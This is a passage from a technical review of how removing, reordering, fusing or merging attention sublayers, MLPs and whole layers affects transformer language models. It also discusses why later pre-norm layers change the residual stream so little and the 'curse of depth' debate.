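They also find the redundancy in untrained models with random parameters. The 2024 version had already tracked MAP-Neo-7B, a model with public checkpoints, through 4.5 trillion tokens of training. The attention sublayers' scores were low throughout and changed slowly, while the MLPs' scores gradually rose.

Averaging may explain part of the result for random models. An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, and the average of n unrelated vectors of equal length is only about 1/√n as long as each of them. When a token attends to 1,000 others, the average is about a thirtieth as long. An MLP doesn't average across tokens, so its output doesn't shrink in this way.

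The finding at random initialisation concerns representational redundancy. A random model has no abilities to lose, so removing its attention cannot show that attention is functionally redundant. The finding does show that a low score can come from the architecture, so a low score is not by itself a sign that training failed to use a sublayer.

Saikumar and Varghese propose a different cause, attention suppression, in which deeper attention sublayers learn to reduce their outputs during training. In three trained models, the length of the attention output relative to the stream is high in early layers, level in the middle and very small near the end. But they measured the models only after training, so they cannot tell whether training produced this decline. The relative length could also fall because the stream grows with depth while the outputs stay about the same size.

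Their pruning method needs no calibration text. The attention score between two tokens depends on the product of the query and key matrices, so they rank sublayers by the size of that product:

m = ‖W_q W_kᵀ‖

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If m is close to zero, all attention scores are close to zero and the attention weights are nearly uniform. The sublayer then adds roughly the same average for every token. Saikumar and Varghese acknowledge that this average could still be large, so a small m does not guarantee a small output.

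The method nevertheless works about as well as cosine scores. With 16 of 40 attention sublayers removed from Llama-2-13B, both methods left average accuracy at 66.4%, compared with 67.8% for the intact model. Only certain attention sublayers are redundant, however. Removing seven at random from Vicuna-13B raised perplexity to 67, while removing seven chosen by either method left it at 6.2.

### Heads that attend to the first token

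Sok and colleagues looked for the cause in individual heads. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads deal with this by putting most of their weight on the first token, a marker that opens every text and carries no meaning. Sok and colleagues score each head by the average weight that it gives this token:

s = (1/T) Σ αₜ,₀

where T is the length of the text and αₜ,₀ is the weight from token t to the first token.

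Attention heads were removed one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a high-scoring head hardly changed MMLU accuracy, whereas removing a low-scoring one sometimes lowered it. High scores are most common in deeper layers, where attention sublayers are also easiest to remove. The single-head test is weak for Llama-3.1-8B because the model has 1,024 heads, and removing almost any one of them would probably have little effect.

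Removing many heads at once is more informative. Sok and colleagues removed about an eighth of the heads, starting with the highest scores, and didn't retrain:

| Model | Eight question sets, intact (%) | Pruned (%) | GSM8K, intact (%) | Pruned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 66.9 | 49.1 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 | 64.1 | 39.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 | 64.3 | 86.1 | 31.7 |

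Without these heads, Qwen3-4B lost nearly two thirds of its score on the GSM8K word problems, although the results on the question sets suggest that the heads do almost nothing. Some heads that usually attend to the first token must therefore contribute when the model works through a calculation. They may attend elsewhere only at the few tokens where their function is needed, which an average over the whole text would hide.

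This explanation is also hard to reconcile with nearly uniform attention. A head that puts 80% of its weight on one token is far from uniform, and in Gemma-3-4B, Sok and colleagues found uniform patterns mainly in the lower layers. Their account fits better with the sparse patterns He and colleagues describe. Saikumar and Varghese's ranking may work for a different reason than the one they give.

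### Long contexts and written answers

Most of the evidence for removing attention comes from short questions with a few given answers. Attention should matter more when the model must use information from thousands of tokens earlier, and He and colleagues included one such test. They gave a version of Llama-2-7B, adapted to long texts, between one and five labelled examples of each of 77 types of bank customer query, then asked it to classify new ones. The prompts ranged from about 2,000 to 14,000 tokens:

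| Sublayers removed | Average accuracy, attention (%) | Average accuracy, MLP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| 2 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| 4 | 61.4 | 54.6 |
| 6 | 58.6 | 38.6 |
| 8 | 48.0 | 39.0 |

He et al. write that removing attention "maintains performance" here, but this is true only when two sublayers are removed. Removing eight reduced the model's accuracy by more than a quarter. In Tropeano et al.'s experiments, removing eight from the ordinary Llama-2-7B lowered its score by only 2 points on ARC-Easy and 1 on BoolQ.

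Attention also loses its advantage as a pruning target on this task when the comparison is between equal numbers of parameters. In Llama-2-7B, eight attention sublayers have about as many parameters as four MLPs. Accuracy was 54.6% after removing the four MLPs and 48.0% after removing the eight attention sublayers. The test used only 100 queries at each length, so the exact gap is uncertain.

The damage is milder when the task is predicting the text of long books. Saikumar and Varghese removed seven attention sublayers, chosen by cosine scores, from Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity rose from 10.07 to 11.59 with 4,000 tokens of context and from 8.97 to 10.45 with 64,000, so the damage hardly grew with context length. But most words in a book are predictable from the nearby text, and average perplexity can hide a failure to retrieve a particular fact from much earlier.

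*AttentionRetriever* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures. It measures how well each attention sublayer's scores identify the paragraphs needed to answer a query. Only some sublayers do this accurately, and most of them are in the second half of the model, where the pruning methods remove the most attention. But Song and colleagues found that deleting any single later layer of Llama-3.1-8B hardly affected the model's ability to look up a stored value. Several later sublayers may be able to retrieve the same information, so removing one would do no harm but removing many could.

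Research on replacing attention supports keeping at least some of it. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), models with full attention were far better than the alternatives at finding a sentence hidden in a long text. The paper attributes this to attention's access to the keys and values of every earlier token, whereas the alternatives keep a less complete record.

He and colleagues tested GSM8K on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and a version of each finetuned on mathematics. With fewer than eight attention sublayers removed, scores stayed stable for every model except the finetuned Llama-2-7B, whose score fell quickly. The ordinary Llama-2-7B scored poorly even before any sublayers were removed, so its stability means little. On one problem about selling duck eggs, the finetuned Mistral still reached the right answer with ten attention sublayers removed, but not in the required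 format. With twelve removed, it subtracted the wrong number of eggs and wrote 16 − 3 − 3 = 11.

Accuracy can also stay level while a model's confidence becomes less reliable. Tropeano and colleagues measured the average gap between how confident a model was in its answers and how often it was right. As they removed attention from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, this gap tended to widen, sometimes without a matching fall in accuracy. In the Qwen3 models, it narrowed on sentiment classification tests. The researchers suggest that it narrowed because confidence and accuracy both fell, so it may not be a real improvement.

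### Released models without attention in some layers

He and colleagues published pruned checkpoints in September 2024, but NVIDIA has taken the idea furthest. Its method, described in *Puzzle* (2024), builds several more efficient replacements for each part of a trained model and trains them by distillation to match the original. One option for a layer is to have no attention. The method then searches for the combination that best preserves quality while meeting speed and memory requirements.

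Applying the search to Llama-3.1-70B produced Nemotron-51B. The search removed the most attention from the later layers and shrank the MLPs in many layers. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports the same approach for two reasoning models: Super, with 49 billion parameters, and Ultra, with 253 billion, which NVIDIA made from Llama-3.1-405B. Removing attention and shrinking MLPs improved speed and memory use more than the other changes the search could make. Removing attention often leaves several MLPs in a row, which NVIDIA then fuses to run in parallel.

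These models show that a capable model can work without attention in some of its layers, but NVIDIA retrained them, so the removed attention may not have been idle. The training of the 49-billion-parameter model included 5 billion tokens in texts of 64,000 tokens and another 5 billion in texts of 128,000 tokens, so it could relearn some of its long-range abilities.

Potential savings in memory and compute also influence what the search removes. For *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026), NVIDIA started from a model that combines attention with Mamba, a design that does not store every earlier token. The original model already had a small KV cache, so NVIDIA kept all its attention and cut the Mamba and MLP parts.

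### Moving information and processing it

Only attention can move information between tokens, so a model that loses its later attention sublayers has to move most of it in earlier layers. Such models still answer short questions, which suggests that the information needed for these questions has usually reached the right token by about two thirds of the way through the layers. The remaining layers can then work mainly on each token separately. The arithmetic experiments by Mamidanna and colleagues are consistent with this, since the numbers in a sum reached the last token in layers 15 and 16 of Llama-3-8B. *FinerCut* offers a similar hypothesis, that several consecutive MLPs jointly process the output of one attention sublayer.

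He et al. add in the 2026 version of their paper that removing MLPs severely impairs the model's ability to tell tokens apart. Attention mixes the tokens' vectors and so tends to make them more alike, whereas an MLP can respond differently to small differences between them. This may be why a model can lose many attention sublayers but fewer MLPs. When the same number of parameters is removed, however, removing attention has only a small advantage in some models and none in others, so the difference in how many sublayers a model can lose is not evidence that an attention parameter does less than an MLP parameter.

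Some MLPs also seem to matter more for using the text than for recalling facts. Without 16 of its MLPs, Llama-2-70B scored 69.1% on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects. This was slightly more than when intact. But its accuracy on BoolQ, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, fell from 83.8% to 53.6%. The remaining 64 MLPs may still store most of the model's knowledge, but the ones that pruning removes first evidently do not. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that attention only moves information while the MLPs store what the model knows.

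## Running layers in parallel, swapping them and merging them

Deleting a layer removes both its parameters and one of the model's sequential steps. When a deletion does damage, we can't tell which of the two the model needed. Several groups have separated them by keeping all the parameters and either changing the order of the layers or running several layers at once.

### What layers lose when they share an input

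Let x be the residual stream that enters two consecutive layers. Write f(x) for everything the lower layer adds to it, and g for what the upper layer adds:

- In sequence: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))
- In parallel: x + f(x) + g(x)
- With the lower layer deleted: x + g(x)

The parallel version gives both layers the same input x and adds both outputs to it. It differs from the original by g(x + f(x)) − g(x), which is the change in the upper layer's output caused by the lower layer's output. Deleting the lower layer removes both this change and f(x).

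When f(x) is small, the response is approximately J f(x), where J is the matrix of g's partial derivatives at x. The upper layer works on a normalised copy of the stream, so g(x) = G(Norm(x)) for some function G. Differentiating RMSNorm gives

g(x + f(x)) − g(x) ≈ √d · G′ f⊥(x) / ‖x‖

Here d is the hidden dimension, G′ is the matrix of G's partial derivatives, and f⊥(x) is the part of f(x) perpendicular to x. The part along x only changes the stream's length, and normalisation removes that change. The error is therefore small if the lower layer adds little compared with the length of the stream, or if the upper layer's output changes little when its input moves in the direction of that addition.

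Suppose each layer adds a vector one tenth as long as the residual stream, and the upper layer's output changes in proportion to its input. Running two layers in parallel then loses the upper layer's response to the lower layer's output, which is about a tenth of the upper layer's output, or 1% of the stream's length. Deleting one of the layers loses 10%. The advantage shrinks as more layers run in parallel. Ten layers form 45 pairs, so the lost responses could add up to 45% of the stream's length if they all pointed the same way, or about 7% if their directions were unrelated. Deleting all ten layers would lose 100% in the first case and about 32% in the second.

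This estimate fails if the upper layer depends specifically on what the lower one has just written. If the lower layer computes 42 + 20 and the upper layer subtracts 15 from the result, the upper layer has nothing to subtract from when the two run in parallel. All of its useful output is then lost, however short f(x) is.

### Reordering the middle layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, compare layers to painters on an assembly line who each add strokes to the same canvas. They left the layers at both ends of Llama-2-7B alone and changed a growing block in the middle, without retraining. The tests were ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K and LAMBADA, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and the intact model scores 1. The table lists the changes from least to most harmful, judged by the median score:

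| Change to the middle layers | Parameters kept | Sequential steps kept |
|---|---|---|
| In parallel, with the result fed back through twice more | All | Three |
| Random order | All | All, in the wrong order |
| Reverse order | All | All, in the wrong order |
| In parallel, once | All | One |
| Skipped | None | None |
| Replaced with copies of the centre layer | One layer's | All |

Every change that kept all the parameters did less harm than skipping the layers. Repeating the centre layer kept the number of steps but lost most of the parameters, and it did by far the most harm. The middle layers therefore do different things, even though their order only partly matters. However, some of the harm from repetition arises because the same layer keeps pushing the residual stream in similar directions until it no longer resembles what the later layers normally receive.

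Sun and colleagues averaged the parallel layers' outputs instead of adding up their contributions, which makes the test harsher than the equations above imply. The average of n outputs of the form x + fᵢ(x) is x + (1/n) Σ fᵢ(x), so running five layers in parallel adds only a fifth of the sum of their contributions. This may be why running layers in parallel did worse than reversing their order, which the researchers found curious.

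It may also explain why feeding the result back through the same layers helped. The best number of passes rose roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, as expected if each pass restores part of what averaging removed. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that some layers contribute only after others have added something for them to work on. Repeated passes would help under either explanation, so the experiment can't be used to tell which is right.

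Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a much smaller change of order, swapping each pair of neighbouring layers in turn. They compared each swap with deleting one of the pair, using a million tokens of varied text. In the middle of GPT-2 and Pythia models, swapping did less harm than deletion. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions after such changes. This range must exclude the first layer, because changing it was catastrophic in every model.

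They take the result as a sign that some operations in the network commute, meaning that their order doesn't affect the outcome. The equations are also consistent with a weaker reading. Swapping two layers removes the upper layer's response to the lower one and adds the lower layer's response to the upper one, so it does little harm whenever both responses are small, even if neither is zero.

### Fusing runs of MLPs

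NVIDIA's models without attention in some layers allow a cleaner test, because they contain long runs of MLPs with nothing in between. Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues (2025), in *FFN Fusion*, replace a run of k MLPs with

x + MLP₁(Norm(x)) + MLP₂(Norm(x)) + … + MLPₖ(Norm(x))

This sum exactly equals the output of one wider MLP, so the only approximation is giving all k MLPs the same input. The wider MLP's gate, up and down matrices are each made by joining the corresponding matrices of the k MLPs. The joined gate and up matrices produce all the intermediate values at once, and the joined down matrix adds up the outputs.

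Fusing 49 consecutive MLPs into four wide ones in the model that became Ultra lowered MMLU only from 84.2% to 82.8% before any further training. The score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades written answers out of ten, fell from 8.83 to 8.35. Distillation on about 65 billion tokens then raised both scores above their starting values, to 85.2% and 9.10. Fusion increased the speed for a single user by 12%, from 63 to 71 tokens per second.

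To find out whether the MLPs were needed at all, Bercovich and colleagues compared fusing with removing in a 49-billion-parameter model made from Llama-3.1-70B. They removed the least important MLPs first, and took them only from the runs they had fused. The combined score gives MMLU and MT-Bench equal weight:

| Change, without retraining | Drop in combined score | Reduction in latency |
|---|---|---|
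| 26 MLPs fused into 3 | 3.5% | 10% |
| 15 MLPs removed | 5% | 7.5% |
| 20 MLPs removed | 8.7% | 11% |

At about the same speed, removing MLPs reduced performance two and a half times as much as fusing them. Performance depended on the parameters of these MLPs but little on their order. In a second experiment that supports this, reversing the order of the MLPs in four runs of five to eight consecutive MLPs gave combined scores within about 0.2 points of those from fusing the same runs.

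The measurements also fit the error formula. In both models, each layer's addition is almost orthogonal to the residual stream, so normalisation removes hardly any of it. But in the fused regions the additions are short compared with the stream, which keeps the lost responses small.

The damage grows as the fused runs get longer. Fusing the 26 MLPs into 12, 6, 3 and 2 lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.87 to 8.72, 8.54, 8.30 and 8.25 respectively, while MMLU never fell by more than 0.8 points. Written answers degrade more than multiple-choice answers here, as they do when layers are deleted.

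Whole layers, with their attention, are harder to run in parallel. Bercovich and colleagues looked for groups of four consecutive layers that depended little on one another. To measure how much one layer depends on another, they deleted the lower one and recorded how far the direction of the upper one's addition changed. This is close to a direct measurement of the response that a parallel arrangement loses. They then ran the most independent groups in parallel in the 49-billion-parameter model:

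| Groups of four layers in parallel | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 8.87 |
| One | 80.5 | 8.67 |
| Two | 80.0 | 8.67 |
| Three | 77.9 | 8.20 |
| Four | 56.1 | 6.62 |

Eight layers could run this way with little loss of performance, but running sixteen caused a sharp drop. The last group added (layers 26 to 29) came from earlier in the stack, so the drop may be due as much to the position of those layers as to the number run in parallel.

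### Turning two layers into one

Fusing MLPs shortens a model without making it smaller. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FlattenGPT*, flatten pairs of whole layers in a similar way, and then prune the resulting wide layers back to normal size. With A for the attention sublayers and M for the MLPs, each including its normalisation, a flattened pair computes

x̃ = x + A₁(x) + A₂(x)

output = x̃ + M₁(x̃) + M₂(x̃)

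The original order was A₁, M₁, A₂, M₂. After flattening, A₂ no longer receives the output of A₁ or M₁, M₂ no longer receives the output of M₁, and M₁ now receives the output of A₂. The method flattens the adjacent layers whose streams are most similar. These are mostly in the later part of the model but exclude the last layer or two.

Xu and colleagues flattened eight layers of Llama-2-7B into their neighbours, and compared this with deleting the same eight. Flattening kept 98% of the accuracy on five question sets and raised perplexity by 19%, compared with 80% and 319% for deletion. For these layers too, keeping the parameters mattered much more than keeping the order.

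The perplexity figure overstates how much deleting layers generally hurts, because the method chose these layers to be flattened rather than deleted. In the same paper, deleting seven layers chosen by SLEB, which tests perplexity directly, raised perplexity by only 67%.

The pruning step keeps the attention heads with the largest outputs and the MLP neurons that are hardest to reconstruct from the others. It then adjusts the down-projection matrix by least squares to compensate for the missing neurons. With 21% of its parameters removed and no retraining, Llama-2-7B averaged 62.5%, compared with 58.2% after deleting layers by BI and 69.0% when intact.

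Xu and colleagues report that FlattenGPT keeps 90 to 96% of performance when it compresses Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen-1.5 models by 20%, but their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 show only 87%. Guessing would score 35% on these tests, so Llama-2-7B keeps 91% of its total score but only 81% of its score above guessing.

Flattening can also give lower accuracy than narrowing alone, which the comparison with deletion doesn't show. When Xu and colleagues used the same pruning method to narrow Llama-2-7B without flattening it, accuracy was 65.8%, more than three points higher than that of the flattened model at the same size. However, flattening speeds up generation more. At 20% compression, a flattened Llama-2-70B generated text 27% faster than the original, while one narrowed with SliceGPT was only 5% faster.

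Sliding-window merging combines the parameters of several layers instead of their outputs. *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of formula as LaCo. It is an early version of the paper that mixed depth and width pruning.

The method differs mainly in merging a variable number of layers at a time. It extends a window of layers downwards from near the top of the stack for as long as the merged model passes a similarity test like LaCo's, then starts another window below. It leaves the first two layers and the last one unchanged because their outputs are the least similar to those of other layers.

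Because layers are nonlinear, adding their parameters gives a different result from adding their outputs. Merging also loses the order of the layers and leaves only as many parameters as one of the originals had, which makes it closer to deleting layers than to flattening them.

After a 20% cut by Ding and colleagues' method and light retraining, Llama-2-7B scored 61.9% on seven question sets, compared with 58.4% for Shortened LLaMA, which deletes layers, and 59.3% for LLM-Pruner. At a 35% cut, their method scored 51.9%, slightly below Shortened LLaMA (52.3%) and LLM-Pruner (52.4%). On Vicuna-7B, it was still ahead at 35%, with 56.3% compared with 53.5% for Shortened LLaMA and 54.6% for LLM-Pruner.

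Flattening layers does better than merging them, mainly before retraining. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-3-8B with about 16% of the model removed. The flattened model scored 66.2% on five question sets and the merged model scored 62.3%. After the same kind of light finetuning, they scored 70.4% and 70.1%. The finetuning can apparently recover most of what merging lost, at least on multiple-choice questions.

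### Where the order matters

The first layer is the clearest exception. Deleting it, or swapping it with the second, made next-token predictions highly uncertain in every model Lad and colleagues tested. They suggest that this layer works as an extension of the embedding, converting raw tokens into the form the rest of the network uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) notes that image networks with residual connections also depend unusually heavily on their first layer. The cause may therefore not be specific to language.

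Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some models, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Bercovich and colleagues also found that the last MLP of a long run is sensitive to fusing. When they fused the last MLPs of both runs in the 49-billion-parameter model along with the rest, the MT-Bench score fell from 8.25 to 7.30, while MMLU hardly changed. Fusing a shorter run that ended with one of the same MLPs did little harm, so the length of the run also matters.

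Lad and colleagues propose that the ends and the middle differ because a model works in four stages:

1. Detokenization: early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers falls mostly on nearby tokens.
2. Feature engineering: the next layers work out properties such as which meaning of "bank" a sentence uses.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about the middle of the stack, many neurons together raise the probability of plausible next tokens.
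4. Residual sharpening: in the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens become more common, and the prediction becomes more definite.

If several neurons in different layers support the same prediction, removing or moving one layer should do little harm, which fits the finding that the middle layers are robust. But the deletion and swap experiments only distinguish the first and last layers from the middle ones. The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling rests on other evidence, some of it weak. For example, a simple classifier trained to detect word meaning from the residual stream did best in the middle layers, but its accuracy peaked only a little above 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate and say that one layer may take part in several stages.

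Mathematics is the main exception within the middle layers. As Sun and colleagues ran more layers in parallel, scores fell gradually on every test except the math test GSM8K, where they dropped steeply. Averaging the layers' outputs may explain part of that drop, but it can't explain all of it, because scores on GSM8K and the ARC science questions also fell most when the layers ran in reverse order, where no averaging weakened what each layer added.

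Running only three middle layers in parallel caused arithmetic errors in one shopping problem. The model still set out the right calculations, but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 and 42 × 3 as 142. Such errors would be expected if one layer depends on a result that another has just written. They are also consistent with the arithmetic experiments by Mamidanna and colleagues, in which later layers used numbers gathered in two middle layers.

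Neither *FFN Fusion* nor *FlattenGPT* includes a separate mathematics test, so their good results may not extend to calculation. After distillation and further tuning, though, the fused Ultra scored 86.6% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, compared with 86.0% for the original Llama-3.1-405B. Given enough training, a model with 49 of its MLPs fused into four steps can evidently still do this kind of work.

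## Why later layers change the residual stream so little

In pre-norm models, later layers tend to have low Block Influence (BI) scores. Addition alone would produce such scores, because each layer adds its output to a stream that already contains the outputs of all earlier layers. Low scores are therefore not enough to show that later layers do little work.

### What addition does by itself

Suppose the embedding has length 1, and every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the stream. No layer then repeats what another has written. By Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths add up, so the stream has length √l when it enters layer l and √(l + 1) when it leaves. If uₗ is the layer's addition, then hₗ · uₗ = 0 and

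cos(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) = hₗ · (hₗ + uₗ) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖hₗ₊₁‖) = l / (√l √(l + 1)) = √( l / (l + 1) )

| Layer | Length of the stream entering it | Cosine, input to output | BI | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 45° |
| 8 | 2.83 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 19° |
| 31 | 5.57 | 0.98 | 0.016 | 10° |

Layer 31 has about a nineteenth of the BI of layer 1, so pruning by BI would remove it long before layer 1. Yet each layer's addition makes up the same share of the final stream after 31 layers, 1/32 of its squared length, so BI in this example depends only on a layer's position.

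A late layer can avoid this dilution by writing longer vectors. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) makes the same calculation and finds that a layer needs an output of length about √L to overwrite the output of L earlier layers. In trained models, outputs grow with depth, which the paper attributes mainly to the learned factors in normalisation, because regularisation during training keeps the weight matrices small.

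The example still describes trained models fairly well on average. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured the length of each layer's addition relative to the stream and averaged it over all layers. The last column gives the average for equal additions at right angles, leaving out the embedding:

| Model | Layers | Measured ratio | Ratio for equal additions at right angles |
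|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

An average can hide large differences between early and late layers, so the match does not show that the additions really are equal.

Men and colleagues make a similar argument in an appendix, without assuming right angles. They start from a known result about pre-norm transformers with random parameters: after L layers, the expected squared length of the stream lies between (1 + L/2)d and (1 + 3L/2)d, where d is the hidden dimension. Its length therefore grows roughly as √L. The output f of a sublayer stays about the same size at every depth, because the sublayer works on a normalised copy of the stream. It follows that

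cos(h_L, h_L₊₁) ≥ (‖h_L‖ − ‖f‖) / ‖h_L₊₁‖

The subtraction covers the worst case, in which the addition points in the opposite direction to the stream. The bound approaches 1 only slowly as L grows. With the lengths in the first table, it guarantees a cosine of only 0.61 at layer 8 and 0.81 at layer 31.

Men and colleagues state that their derivation holds only for randomly initialised models. Training can break both of its assumptions, since the additions can grow longer with depth and line up with one another. To test the conclusion, they trained a pre-norm model and a post-norm one, which normalises the stream after each addition. Each layer's input and output were more alike in the pre-norm model, but the post-norm model diverged after about 26 billion tokens, so the comparison covers only early training.

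### Comparing every layer with every other

BI compares only neighbouring points in the stack. Gahtan and colleagues compare the streams at all depths and combine the results into one number, which they call effective depth. They run 10,000 passages through a model and, at each layer, average the token vectors of each passage into one. If Hᵢ is the table of these averages after layer i, with one row per passage and the mean of each column subtracted, the similarity of layers i and j is their centred kernel alignment (CKA):

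CKA(i, j) = ‖HⱼᵀHᵢ‖² / ( ‖HᵢᵀHᵢ‖ ‖HⱼᵀHⱼ‖ )

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the passages in the same pattern, apart from a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. With ρ(k) for the average CKA of layers that are k apart, the effective depth of a model with L layers is

D = L / ( 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k) ), summed over k = 1 to L − 1

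This equals 1 divided by the average CKA over all L² pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. D equals L if no two layers are alike and 1 if all of them are.

Suppose now that all the additions are equal in size and uncorrelated with each other. The stream after layer j contains j additions, and i of them were already there after layer i, which makes CKA(i, j) equal to i/j. Averaged over all pairs, this comes to (L + 1)/(2L), so

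D = 2L / (L + 1)

This reference value, the effective depth if every layer wrote something entirely new, is below 2 for any number of layers.

For Llama-3.1-8B, L is 32 and the reference is 64/33, or 1.94. The measured value is 1.47, 24% lower. This corresponds to an average CKA of 0.68 between pairs of layers, compared with 0.52 for uncorrelated additions. Gahtan and colleagues tested sixteen models, and fifteen were 20 to 44% below their references. The gap is largest in most of the Qwen3.5 models and smallest in Mistral-7B.

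Adjusting the reference to use each model's measured addition sizes and include the embedding did not remove the gap in any model. Including the measured similarity between additions more than removed it. For Llama-3.1-8B, this version predicts an effective depth of about 1.06, well below the actual value. Correlated additions are therefore enough to account for the gap, though the calculation overstates their effect.

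"Correlated" here refers to CKA, which ignores rotation. Two layers that distinguish passages in the same way have a CKA of 1 even if they write those distinctions in perpendicular directions. Averaging over tokens also hides much of what a layer writes about individual words, so CKA mostly measures whether layers separate whole passages in new ways.

Gahtan and colleagues refuse to read a low effective depth as unused depth, and their results give several reasons:

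- Layers that never repeat one another already score below 2.
- Models with random weights score about as low as trained ones. Llama-3.1-8B scores about 1.1 with random weights, so training raised its effective depth, while in the Qwen3.5 models it lowered it.
- Among five Qwen3.5 models, those with a lower effective depth per layer score higher on MMLU. The larger models also have more layers, so this does not show that similarity helps, but it is the opposite of what wasted depth would predict.
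- The value is sensitive to the first token, whose vector in Llama-3.1-8B is up to 310 times as long as the others. Measuring at the next token instead widens that model's gap from 24% to 41%. Gemma-3-12B, the one model above its reference, falls below it when every token vector has the same length.

They also trained a small 12-layer model in which each sublayer first multiplied the stream by a factor γ. Reducing γ from 1 to 0.75 did not change effective depth. Reducing it to 0.5 or 0.25 raised effective depth, but the model then learned little more than character frequencies. At least in this model, large changes in the stream from layer to layer were a sign of failed training.

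### The curse of depth

The geometry explains why later layers score low, but it leaves open whether they also learn less than they could. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that they do, and that pre-norm is the cause. Their argument concerns how a sublayer's output responds to small changes in its input:

∂(x + f(Norm(x))) / ∂x = I + (∂f / ∂Norm) (∂Norm / ∂x)

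I is the identity matrix. The normalisation step divides by the size of the stream, so the second term shrinks as the stream grows. In a deep layer the expression approaches I, and a small change to the input passes through almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues plot these derivatives for Llama-2-7B and find that they look increasingly like the identity in later layers.

A layer can have a derivative close to the identity and still do useful work. Suppose a layer adds a unit vector that depends only on the direction of its input. If the residual stream becomes twice as long, the derivative of the added vector halves, because a small change of fixed size now turns the stream half as far. But the layer still adds a different vector for each direction, so it distinguishes tokens as well as before.

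It is also doubtful that the stream grows as fast as claimed. Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that its variance (the average squared size of its entries) grows exponentially with depth, but their proof only places the growth between linear and exponential. If every addition has a bounded length, the stream's length grows by at most a fixed amount per layer, so its variance grows at most quadratically. The influence of later layers fades because of this slower growth. Exponential growth would require additions that grow in proportion to the stream, and later layers would then change its direction as much as earlier ones.

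Their experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Removing single later layers from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models hardly affected MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, the early layers were dispensable on a reading test and the later ones were important. BERT also differs from these models in its training task, so Sun and colleagues trained two LLaMA-style models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalise. The later layers still mattered most in the post-norm model, while in the pre-norm model most layers after the first could be removed without much loss on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. However, these models' accuracy had little room to fall. A pre-norm model about twice the size scored only 40% on ARC-Easy even after finetuning, and guessing would score about 25%.

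### Scaling down the normalised input

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling as a remedy. It multiplies the normalised copy of the stream in layer l by 1/√l and adds no parameters. In the small model, it held the variance in the last layer to about 25, compared with 175 under ordinary pre-norm.

LayerNorm Scaling lowered perplexity at every size tested. Perplexity fell from 26.7 to 25.8 with 130 million parameters, from 21.9 to 20.4 with 250 million, and from 17.0 to 15.7 with 1 billion. In a model with 7 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50, about a 17% reduction in perplexity. Part of the gain at the small sizes comes from a weak baseline. Scaled initialisation, an older technique that starts some matrices with smaller values in deeper models, achieved 60 to 70% of the improvement in the two smallest models. But in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo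 model that already used a form of scaled initialisation, replacing that initialisation with LayerNorm Scaling reduced perplexity from 19.3 to 17.3.

The reason the method works is less clear. If the weights stayed the same, a smaller input would give a smaller output, so later layers should change the stream even less. If the additions in the first example had length 1/√l, the cosine at layer 31 would rise from 0.984 to 0.997. Any greater use of later layers must therefore come from the weights the model learns under this scaling.

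In the 130-million-parameter model, removing single layers did suggest that later layers were used more than under pre-norm: removing them hurt more, and the damage was spread more evenly over the stack. Sun and colleagues also report angular distances above 0.6 between neighbouring layers. By their formula, that would mean each layer turns the residual stream by more than a right angle. The values are probably rescaled, as in another of the paper's plots, and show only a relative difference.

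Other papers have not reproduced LayerNorm Scaling's benefit for depth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested it with several measures of how much later layers contribute, and found "no discernible benefit over the baseline in depth utilisation". Later layers contributed more in models that started with fewer layers and gained the rest during training, with or without LayerNorm Scaling. How a model is trained therefore affects how much it uses its later layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a different change and trains models with up to 512 layers, found that LayerNorm Scaling made results worse beyond 96 layers. Ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 layers but got worse at 512.

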